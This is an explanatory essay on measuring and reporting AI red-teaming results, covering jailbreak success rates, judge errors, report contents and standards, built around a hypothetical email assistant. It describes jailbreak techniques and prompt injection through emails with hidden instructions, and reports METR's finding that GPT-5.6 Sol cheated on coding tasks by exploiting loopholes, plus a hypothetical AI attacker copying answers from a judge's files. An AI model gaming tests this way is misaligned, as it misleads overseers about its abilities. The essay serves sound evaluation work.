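Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature of 0.8 when they put 50 harmful requests to a 7B Llama 2 model. No request succeeded with one answer each, but with 100 answers each, an AI judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests. The figure was about 42% in an informal check by hand. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

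Changing the number of tries can also reverse a ranking. On another small model, Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story with one that repeatedly rewrites it. When the rewriting attack could use up to 25 responses and the story attack could use only one, their success rates were 64% and 32%. When each could use at most five, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and the story attack's rose to 66%. In the second comparison, the researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. They do not claim that the results are statistically significant.

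The right counting rule depends on the threat model. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreaks, cites the view that success within many tries reflects operational risk better than success on one try. That suits the email company's outsider, who gets 20 emails per goal, but the threat from the careless employee calls for a one-try rate. If the company charts the two rates side by side, the outsider will look more dangerous partly because he had 20 chances.

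### "Harmful" requests that break no policy

The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues were each supposed to violate one of 16 categories of rules drawn from AI companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, the requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in some categories. With rates this high, either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests weren't harmful.

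Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that seemed harmless. In the adult-content category, one asks for tips on using adult dating apps and another asks how subscriptions on adult websites work. Of the ten requests in the political category, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Several only ask whether the model can do something, such as help build an AI system for lobbying, and a model can say yes and ask for details without doing any lobbying. The researchers also read Llama 3's answers and found that it refused the one request that was a clear violation.

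Chu and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks succeeded most often in the political category, at over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI explicitly prohibits political activities. A high success rate on political requests mostly shows that the models answer borderline questions.

The email company could make the same mistake. Suppose that 10 of its 50 goals are to obtain facts already on its website, such as the phone number of the head of sales. The assistant gives away all 10 and leaks data for 2 of the other 40 goals. The overall success rate is 24%, but the rate for confidential data is 5%.

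Even if every request is harmful, a higher success rate in one category doesn't prove that a model is more vulnerable there, because the requests in that category may be easier. Chouldechova and colleagues think the comparison is reasonable if the requests in each category reflect what real users send. The comparison then shows which harm is more common in use.

### How a judge's errors change the rate

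Let *a* be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognizes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. Real successes make up a share *a* of all responses, and the judge recognizes a fraction TPR of them, which adds TPR × *a* to the reported rate. Failed attacks make up the remaining 1 − *a*, and the judge's false alarms add FPR × (1 − *a*). Therefore:

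expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can get different scores from the same judge:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected reported rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe, although attacks succeed equally often on both systems. Reporting the judge's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge is 80% accurate in both cases.

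Real judges treat models differently. One group of jailbreak researchers noticed that its judges often mistook a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same group's results, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, giving 64% and 36%.

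False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. With a true rate of 1%, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, the expected reported rate is 0.9% + 4.95% = 5.85%, so about 85% of the reported successes are false alarms. If the company then makes a change that halves the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate falls only to about 5.4%, and the company could easily conclude that the change did nothing.

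Repeated tries make this worse, because the judge has more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if its mistakes are independent, a judge with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly count 39.5% of goals as reached after 50 tries each, even if no attack worked. With the email company's 20 tries per goal, the figure would be 18%. A team that checks its judge on single responses therefore has to check it again under the counting rule it will use.

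### Correcting the rate

If the team knows both error rates, it can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. The formula above is the same as:

reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *a*

Subtracting FPR from both sides and dividing by TPR − FPR gives:

*a* = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in this way for AI judges. It gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 for System A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 for System B, both of which equal 50%. To estimate the judge's error rates, people label a sample of transcripts and compare their labels with the judge's.

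Correcting for a classifier's errors sometimes barely changes the measured rate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, and it flagged 26.1% of the add-ons. On a hand-checked set of 200, the classifier had caught 82.5% of the vulnerable add-ons and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the others. The missed add-ons and the false alarms almost canceled out, so the corrected figure was 26.5%.

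For rare failures, the correction depends heavily on the estimated false positive rate (FPR). The reported rate of 5.85% becomes 1% after correction if the FPR is 5%, but 2.2% if the FPR is 4%, and an impossible negative value if it is 6%. To estimate an FPR of about 5% to within one percentage point, people would have to label a representative sample of roughly 1,800 failed attacks. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates estimated from a convenience sample can make the correction wrong.

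The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge can barely tell successes from failures. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, the team divides by 0.10, so a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the uncertainty can grow sharply in such cases. If the two rates are equal, the verdicts contain no information about which attacks worked, and the formula divides by zero.

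A reported rate of zero can be just as uninformative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge checking agents that handle customers' transactions recognized only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper concludes that a judged rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have labeled some of the transcripts. If the email company's judge catches only one leak in five, the 1% upper bound from its 300 clean tries rises to 5%.

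A safer approach is to rely on the judge as little as possible. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment, the AI judge flagged too many violations. *ScopeBench* therefore reported a minimum rate that counted only violations a program could verify and a second rate that added the judge's verdicts, and used the corrected rate only as a check. If the email company's mail server confirmed leaks for 3 of 50 goals and the judge flagged 4 more, the company could report a rate of at least 6%, or 14% if the judge is right about all four.

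### How well AI judges do

Nguyen and colleagues had three judges score eight kinds of attack on three small models. One judge looked only for typical refusal phrases. Another was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was an AI model, Qwen3-30B, given written instructions to check whether a response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

An attack that translated requests into less widely used languages had a success rate of 96.0% by the phrase check, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by Qwen3. In 31 of 50 responses, one model simply translated the request back into English, and the phrase check counted these as successes because they contained no refusal. But the classifier was stricter than Qwen3 on the science-fiction attack, finding no successes where Qwen3 found a success rate of 37.3%. Nobody has independently checked Qwen3's verdicts in this setting, so the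 study gives stronger evidence that the choice of judge matters than it does about which judge is right.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four models under five kinds of attack and compared them with AI judges' labels. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four judges built for safety testing often did little better than guessing. With plain requests, one of them was right about 45% of the time on responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on those from a larger Gemma model. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

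The judges could be much more accurate on a whole test than they were here. To save effort, the researchers labeled only responses that another AI judge had already marked as harmful. That removed most of the obvious refusals, which any judge would probably get right.

The study is stronger evidence about false alarms. Of the 6,642 responses that the first judge had flagged, people rated only 1,437 as harmful, or about 22%. (The paper apparently swaps the percentages, printing 78% beside that count and 22% beside the 5,205 harmless responses.) In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms. Best-of-N generates many responses and keeps the one a judge rates as most harmful, so it also tends to select responses that the judge has wrongly rated as harmful. The researchers corrected each rate by multiplying it by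 the share of flagged responses that were really harmful, which removes false alarms but can't add the successes that the first judge missed.

Judges can also err in opposite directions within one study. Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues (2026), in *FERRET*, tested an automated attacker from Meta that combines text and images. An AI judge, LlamaGuard, scored all its conversations with Llama Maverick, and trained people labeled samples:

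| FERRET's attacks | Success rate, AI judge | Success rate, people |
|---|---|---|
| Three turns | 21.7% | 27.4% of 1,000 |
| One turn | 13.7% | 6% of 250 |

Three-turn attacks worked about 1.6 times as often as one-turn attacks according to the AI judge, and more than four times as often according to the human judges. If the samples were random, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap between the AI and human judges for either type of attack.

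When people judged the attacks, FERRET had 15 successes in a sample of 250 (6%), and an older attacker, FLIRT, had 12 in a sample of the same size (4.8%). Mehrabi and colleagues say the human labels align with the automated results, mainly because FERRET led in both, but the gap in the human labels is so small that the two tools could easily be equally good at one-turn attacks.

These studies and the errors the Fujitsu researchers found in 2024 suggest that the email company should have a person read every reported success. This removes most false alarms and is quick if there are a dozen successes. Missed leaks are harder to find and require the mail server's records.

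### Scoring the request and the response separately

A yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a vague hint from a working weapon. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe a more detailed method that their company, Scale, uses to test whether models will help hackers.

Graders first score the request from the prompt alone, before reading the response, because the response can make the request look more or less malicious than it is. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to do. A user who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only has to find a target.

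The two scores together determine whether a finding is critical, high or medium. The more harmful the request, the less the model has to give away before it fails. For example, a working scanner that looks for security holes is a medium finding if the user wanted it to check his own code, but a critical one if he named a victim. Graders score the conversation as a whole, because three harmless-looking answers can add up to a working tool. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. To test for this, Scale writes four versions of a request on the same topic and checks whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

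Scoring the request separately would probably have exposed the problem with the questions about adult dating apps, because a grader would have marked them as harmless before seeing any answers. Scale AI has a commercial interest in clients believing that good scoring needs experts, since it does this work for AI developers, companies and public bodies, and advertises thousands of trained red-teamers.

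Scale's headline figures come from a simpler method. In September 2026, it put 1,849 prompts to six models, and an AI judge marked a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, whose weights anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model produced them on fewer than 16%, and the best two on fewer than 1%. The formula for judge error implies that a judge that reports less than 1% for a model can't have a false positive rate much above 1% on that model's responses. The judge might still have missed real violations, and its false positive rate might be higher on the other models.

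The email company would have to adapt this method, because the person making the request is not the attacker. An employee's request to summarize the inbox is harmless, even if the emails in it are malicious. But asking what the attacker would still have to supply is useful. If the assistant tells the attacker only which folder holds the customer list, he still needs a way into the folder. The company could record this as a minor finding, which would settle the earlier disagreement between the tester and the product manager.

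### Three scores for one model

A scoring rule can also change what a test appears to show about a model's abilities. In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR reported on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

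METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The result depended on how METR counted the runs in which Sol broke the rules or exploited a loophole. R&D World gives the three values:

| How METR treated cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
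| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Its usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether Sol completes tasks as instructed, but it may understate Sol's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success may overstate Sol's ability, and it produces a figure far beyond the longest tasks in the test. Leaving out the cheating runs discarded data from some of the most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post because METR had received sensitive information, but the post still included the unflattering finding about cheating.

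This was a test of ability rather than safety, but a red team that uses an AI attacker faces the same choice. Suppose the attacker pursues 50 goals against the email assistant. It steals the data for 6 goals, copies the answers from the judge's files for 10, and fails at 34. The success rate is 12% if copying counts as failure, 15% if the team leaves those runs out, and 32% if copying counts as success. The 10 copied answers don't show whether the attacker could have succeeded without copying, so the team should rerun those goals with the files hidden.

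### When one failure is enough

Many red-teamers could reply that they don't need a success rate because they are looking for proof that a failure can happen. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude such work from their criticism and agree that it produces valuable examples and reveals problems nobody had thought of. If a tester gets the email assistant to send one customer record to an outsider, and the mail server confirms it, the engineers can start on a repair without knowing whether the attack works 2% or 12% of the time.

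A single example also avoids most of the problems with judges, since a person can check it carefully. But the tester still needs a sound definition of failure. For example, showing that a chatbot will give advice on dating apps doesn't demonstrate a failure, because the chatbot is permitted to answer that question.

Comparing the safety of two versions of an assistant requires success rates as well as examples of successful attacks. If the red team finds nine leaks in the old version and four in the new one, the sales director will probably say that the new one is more than twice as safe. But if the team sent 900 emails to the old version and 200 to the new one, the new version leaked at twice the rate, 2% compared with 1%. To compare the two versions, the company has to use the same goals and number of tries for both, give the attackers the same chance to adapt, and check the judge's verdicts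 separately for each.

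## Reporting the exercise, and the lack of shared standards

When the email company's red team finishes, the sales director, a large customer and an outside auditor will have to rely on the written report alone to understand the results. If the report omits how many emails the testers sent or whether the filter was on, these readers can't find out.

### What to put in the report

An outsider needs roughly the following entries to judge the exercise. The details for the email assistant are invented.

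| What to state | Entry for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Threat models | An outside attacker who can only send emails, up to 20 per goal, and knows the assistant's general design; a careless employee who makes one ordinary request. Success criteria attached |
| Target system | The assistant planned for launch, able to read company files and send email. Model version on file, updates frozen during testing |
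| Safeguards | All on in the main round; outgoing filter off in a second round |
| Testers | Two security testers and a programmer, none of whom had seen the filter's rules; four office staff, who wrote the ordinary requests |
| Tools | Inspect, with the company's own scoring code; PyRIT to draft and revise emails, with the turn limit raised to 20. Versions, settings and instructions on file |
| Effort | 30 tester-days. Main round: 968 valid emails for 50 goals, plus 22 failed connections that the team repeated. Separately, 3,000 ordinary requests |
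| Counting rule | A goal counts as reached if any of its 20 emails gets at least one record to the attacker. Each ordinary request counts once |
| Judge | A program that searches the mail server. It caught 57 of 60 test leaks and missed three that were in images. A person confirmed every success |
| Successes | Filter on: 3 of 50 goals (6%, 95% confidence interval 1% to 17%). Filter off: 12 of 50 (24%, interval 13% to 38%) |
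| Null results | With the filter on, no customer record leaked in 25 goals. No file went to the wrong person in 3,000 requests |
| Limits | No calendar invitations, no images, English only, and no attacker who knows the staff personally |
| Control of the report | The company paid the testers. Its head of security approved the text and removed only the working attacks |

The null results need their own row because readers tend to assume they mean the true rate is zero. The team pursued 25 goals involving the customer list and reached none. If those goals are typical of an attacker's, an attacker could still reach up to about 11% of them, at 95% confidence. None of the 3,000 test requests failed, but the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. The company's staff make about 4,000 requests a day, so the test can't rule out about four misdirected files a day.

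The confidence intervals are wide because 50 goals is a small sample. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* warns that a success rate measured in one session may not be reproducible, and suggests estimating it from a series of runs. If each goal independently has a 6% chance of success and the assistant doesn't change, a repeat of the main round would give a rate between 2% and 12% about 93% of the time. A figure of 10% next month therefore wouldn't show that the assistant has become less safe.

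The review also suggests separate success rates for prompts that fit the product and prompts that don't. For a banking chatbot, one rate would cover questions about accounts and loans, and the other would cover everything else. The review would then combine the two, but a reader who sees only the combined figure can't tell which kind of prompt caused the failures, so the email company should report both rates.

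The company should keep the full log so that an auditor can check the summary against it. Working attacks should go only to the engineers who need them, while other readers get the type of attack and its result.

### One published figure against the list

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card (September 2026) does fairly well on the rows for the target system and its safeguards, because for several tests OpenAI says which safeguards were on.

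The card's figure of 99.79% for resistance to attacks hidden in outside material is harder for the email company to use, because the percentage alone doesn't show the counting rule, the strength of the attacker or the accuracy of the judge.

If 0.21% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 20 emails has about a 4% chance of success and one who sends 500 has about a 65% chance. If 0.21% is instead the share of goals that an attacker reached after many tries, the figure already accounts for repeated attempts and the risk is much lower. The strength of the attacker matters as much. In CAISI's experiment with AgentDojo, new attacks raised one model's failure rate from 11% to 81%.

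At rates this low, the judge's mistakes could outnumber the real successes. A judge that wrongly counts one failed attack in 500 as a success would give a success rate of about 0.2% even if no attack had worked, and one that misses half the real successes would give 0.21% when the true rate was 0.42%.

CSET (2025), in a summary of a workshop on AI testing, accepts that companies have understandable reasons to keep details of their testing private, including security and proprietary data. Those reasons apply to working attacks and perhaps to a filter's design. They seem much weaker for the number of tries per goal or the judge's error rate, which would do little to help an attacker.

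### Agreeing on the report before testing starts

These entries are much easier to settle before anyone has found something embarrassing. Cyber red teams settle them in advance in the *rules of engagement*, an agreement between the testers and the host (the organization that owns the system). According to Sinha and colleagues, the agreement sets out the scope, threat model, rules and legal considerations. It can also set deadlines for fixing and publishing flaws.

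The host agrees to say which results it wants and in what form, and to give reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith. The testers agree to stay within the agreed limits, demonstrate each flaw and argue fairly for how serious it is. The two sides then work on repairs together. AI red-teaming often lacks such arrangements, and Sinha and colleagues point out that leading AI companies' usage policies often give no protection to good-faith security researchers. A researcher outside the company may therefore have a reason to withhold a finding.

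Some findings also concern people outside the agreement. In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the finder tells the affected organizations privately and waits to publish so they have time to act. Sinha and colleagues describe a flaw that let researchers extract training data from a model. The researchers told OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Better coordination might have prevented this, though a warning might not have reached the right team at Google in time.

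The email company could face a similar problem. It can fix a badly written filter rule that lets a malicious email through by itself. But if the email gets through because the underlying model obeys a certain kind of hidden instruction, every other customer of that model may have the same weakness, and the company should tell the developer.

Many weaknesses in AI models have no known complete fix. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend recording the general class of weakness separately from each attack that exploits it, as security catalogs already do for ordinary software. If the company blocks one malicious email and marks the finding "fixed", a reader will probably assume that similar emails no longer work. It would be more accurate to have one entry for the blocked email and another, still open, for the assistant's tendency to follow instructions in emails.

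Readers also need to know who controlled a report to weigh it properly. OpenAI staff, for example, had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) ask NIST to set standards for the independence of outside testers, covering who selects and pays them, who chooses the methods, and who decides which results to report and to whom.

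### What people in the field agree on

The CSET workshop in December 2024 brought together people from universities, government and companies. They generally agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods and acknowledged that it had no best practices. Some red-teamers, however, think safety testing can count as red-teaming without imitating an adversary.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds to the confusion. Its *AI Red Teaming* defines the activity as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. Read literally, that excludes any testing a company's red team does on its own products. Sinha and colleagues instead ask whether the team imitates a real adversary. If the email company's own staff imitated a fraud gang, they would be red-teaming by Sinha's definition but not by CISA's. An outside firm that measured how often careless requests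 go wrong would meet only CISA's definition.

There is more agreement that a clean result doesn't prove a system safe, although CSET warns that people often treat red-teaming as a guarantee.

Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) notes that developers may use different techniques to test for the same threat, or may apply the same technique quite differently. This makes it hard to compare the safety of their systems objectively. Anthropic itself describes seven kinds of red-teaming, from expert probing to public contests, and outside testers may get either the standard version of Claude or a non-commercial one with different safeguards, depending on the threat model. These choices make sense for studying different dangers, but they can't produce a single comparable score.

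Anthropic asked governments to fund NIST to write technical standards, and proposed certifying organizations that red-team according to them. Other researchers have found differences in instructions, access and counting rules, which are good evidence for Anthropic's complaint that shared standards are lacking. The case for certification is weaker, because a good standard has to exist before anyone can certify that a tester follows it.

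The February 2026 review, summarizing an earlier report from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describes generative AI red-teaming as fragmented, with limited threat modeling and inconsistent metrics. The earlier report compared the literature on cyber and AI red-teaming. Sinha and colleagues probably rely on the same comparison, so the criticism in both papers probably amounts to one piece of evidence. Chouldechova and colleagues provide more independent support, since they examined jailbreak studies and found that few stated their success criteria.

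CSET suggests that a test of a model's safeguards should perhaps always include an unguarded version for comparison, as the email company does by running a second round with the filter off. It also suggests testing whole systems instead of isolated models, and releasing a product to a small group first so that red-teamers can learn how people use it.

Another suggestion is to measure the *edit distance*, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another, between prompts that defeat different versions of a model. This could help researchers sort successful prompts and check whether the safeguards work as expected. But it measures spelling rather than meaning. "Do send the file" and "Do not send the file" are only four characters apart, counting the space, while an exact translation into Japanese would change almost every character. The email company could use edit distance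 to spot near-copies among its 968 emails, but shouldn't treat it as a measure of how strong the assistant is.

### Guides and draft standards

Several organizations have published guidance or started work on a standard. In July 2024, NIST published a generative AI profile to accompany its general framework for managing AI risks. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of the methods attackers use against AI systems. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have a joint project called AWI TS 42119-7, "Red teaming".

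OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, has produced criteria for choosing vendors, which Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes. It has also produced the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026).

| Document | Legal force | Threat models | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile | Voluntary | Lists risks that an organization can test for | Prescribes none |
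| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | None yet, and voluntary once published unless a law or contract requires it | Scope includes identifying risks, objectives and ways to attack | "Technology-agnostic" |
| MITRE ATLAS | None | Supplies attackers' methods; the user must add the system and the harm | Not a guide to choosing them |
| OWASP vendor criteria | None, unless a buyer writes them into a contract | Separate expectations for simple systems and for agents | Criteria for judging tools and vendors |
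| OWASP manual | None | Planning and mapping the ways to attack are two of its eight phases | Its published summary names none |

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, which had instructed NIST to write red-teaming standards and required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the federal government. NIST's profile had always been voluntary, so the revocation didn't change its legal force. In 2025, after the revocation, CSET was still asking NIST to collect and publish a list of best practices, or at least to keep helping others reach a consensus.

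NIST had also begun a program called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which was to include its own red-teaming evaluation, according to Fenwick's *Developments Toward Standardizing AI 'Red Teaming'* (2024). A shared evaluation could show testers how to red-team, but it wouldn't require companies to follow its methods.

The ISO/IEC project comes closest to a formal standard for red-teaming. The committee registered it on April 15, 2025, at stage 20.00, where new projects enter the work program. Publication is stage 60. In late August 2026, the German standards body DIN still listed it as an "approved work item" (AWI) on its page *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. The scope covers terminology, planning, testing, and procedures for documenting and reporting findings. The document is meant to apply to every type of AI system, so it will probably leave the choice of tools to the user.

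ISO/IEC (2025) published part 2 of the series, an overview of testing AI systems, in November 2025. It tells testers to choose their techniques according to the system's risks, which is compatible with starting from a threat model. Part 8 will cover quality assessment of systems that turn text prompts into text. ISO/IEC lists red-teaming among part 8's methods and says it builds on part 7, which is also unfinished.

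The vendor criteria are the most useful of these documents for a company buying testing. Help Net Security reports that signs of a good vendor include tests written for the client's own system, attacks that continue over several turns, human checks of serious findings, and reports that connect technical failures to business harm. Signs of a bad vendor include presenting stock jailbreaks as original work, promising complete coverage, and checking only what a model writes when the system can also act. A vendor that offered the email company a default scan of the model alone would show the last of these signs.

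OWASP's criteria treat reproducibility as essential, while the February 2026 review argues that repeatability conflicts with how generative models work. These positions are closer than they seem. A vendor can log an attack in enough detail to replay its recorded steps, and can publish its settings so that someone else can repeat the test, but it can't promise that the second test will produce the same success rate. The email company should ask for the log and the settings, and accept a range for the success rate.

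The manual's eight phases are planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. OWASP says that the manual covers safety as well as security, but several of these phases suit attacks much better than accidents. The fraud gang might carry out reconnaissance and try to keep its access, but the careless employee does neither. To test for the employee's mistakes, the company would have to skip those phases and spend the time on realistic requests. ATLAS has the same limit, because an employee who picks the wrong Anna isn't using an attack technique.

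### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act makes some of this mandatory, but only for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most powerful ones. They must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing as part of the evaluation. The Act doesn't specify which attacks to use, how many attempts to make or how to count a success. The international specification for red-teaming is also still in preparation, although the Act refers to standardized protocols.

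Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code treats red-teaming as one of several ways to evaluate a model, alongside question sets, practical tasks and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. A developer can therefore comply without following a set red-teaming script, but it has to explain to the AI Office what it did.

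A European standard could eventually make the requirements more definite. Under EU law, a company that follows a *harmonized* standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) has drafted a standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282, but it isn't harmonized. The draft went out for comment on May 7, 2026, more than eight months after its due date.

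None of this obliges the email company to red-team its assistant in a particular way, because it buys its model from a developer, but a contract might. Fenwick notes that some AI vendors may require customers to red-team before they can benefit from certain indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's legal costs. If the contract says only "the customer must red-team the product", the company and the vendor could disagree about whether a free overnight scan was enough. Before relying on the indemnity, the company should ask what evidence the vendor will accept.

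### For and against a common method

A common method would make results easier to compare. Suppose two firms offer the email company competing assistants, and one reports an attack success rate of 2% and the other 6%. If the first gave its attackers one try per goal and the second gave them 20, the second assistant is probably much safer, since 20 independent tries at 2% would succeed about a third of the time. A buyer without statistical training could easily choose the wrong one. An auditor has a similar problem, because she can't say a company tested properly without some agreement on what proper testing is.

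Shared work could also save money. Ee and colleagues argue that standardizing how developers plan for dangerous incidents would avoid duplicated threat modeling while specialists are scarce. The same should hold for the thousands of smaller companies that use email assistants with similar privileges. They don't each need to work out from scratch that a stranger's email can carry hidden instructions.

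The main argument for waiting to set standards is that methods age quickly. Micah Zenko told IEEE Spectrum that if a system isn't static enough while people test it, "then we're just chasing the past". Attacks also go out of date. A standard that required AgentDojo's original attacks would have made the model in CAISI's experiment look far safer than it was, and a committee might have needed years to replace them. ISO/IEC's red-teaming project was still an approved work item more than 16 months after it was registered, and OpenAI released several generations of models in that time.

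A fixed list of tests also encourages companies to do the minimum. Once a developer knows which prompts an auditor will use, it can train its model on those prompts and improve its score without making the model much safer against anything else. The February 2026 review calls this a Goodhart-style failure, after the principle that a measure loses its value when people optimize for it. Even an honest manager will find it hard to justify another month of open-ended testing if passing the standard test is enough to win a contract.

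But a fast-changing field can still have standards. Sinha and colleagues point out that cyber red-teaming kept its basic structure as it adapted to the internet, cloud computing and networked household devices. CISA makes a similar argument from more than four decades of software testing, and advises people who evaluate AI to build on that experience. Their examples suggest that the agreement on scope, the threat model and the duty to report last, while the attacks go out of date.

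Ee and colleagues make a slightly different proposal, in which guidelines specify what an evaluation should find out, such as whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon, but leave the methods open because rigid ones may soon be obsolete. This keeps companies from having to run outdated tests, but it doesn't solve the problem of comparing results. If a standard required only that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, a company could meet it most easily by hiring weak attackers.

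The alternative is to standardize the report and let companies choose their own attacks and tools. Each company would have to state the threat model, the number of tries, the counting rule, the judge's error rates and other details. It could still hire weak attackers, but it would have to describe them. These requirements should remain useful as attacks change, since readers will still need to know, for example, how many tries the attackers had.

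This seems the best of the available options, but it has weaknesses. Two honest reports may still be impossible to compare, though the reader could see why. Companies could also fill in the entries with phrases like "experienced testers" and "extensive effort", so the standard would have to require hours, numbers and error rates. And a detailed report could become evidence against the company in a lawsuit, so its lawyers might well prefer a shorter one. CSET notes that making AI companies liable for harm might encourage better testing but wouldn't necessarily make them more open about it. One remedy is to give auditors and regulators the full report and publish a version without the sensitive details.

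The case for standard reports rests mostly on experience in other fields. CSET, Anthropic, and Ee and colleagues don't compare companies that use a common format with companies that don't, so it's unclear how much such a format would improve the testing itself. It might mainly help readers draw better conclusions from the results.

The email company can try the idea without waiting for a committee. It can ask both firms that want to sell it an assistant to fill in the same report and pursue the same 50 goals, with 20 emails per goal and all safeguards on. Each firm would choose its own attacks. The company's own red team could then spend a few days testing whichever assistant has the lower reported attack success rate, because firms have little reason to attack their own products as hard as they can.
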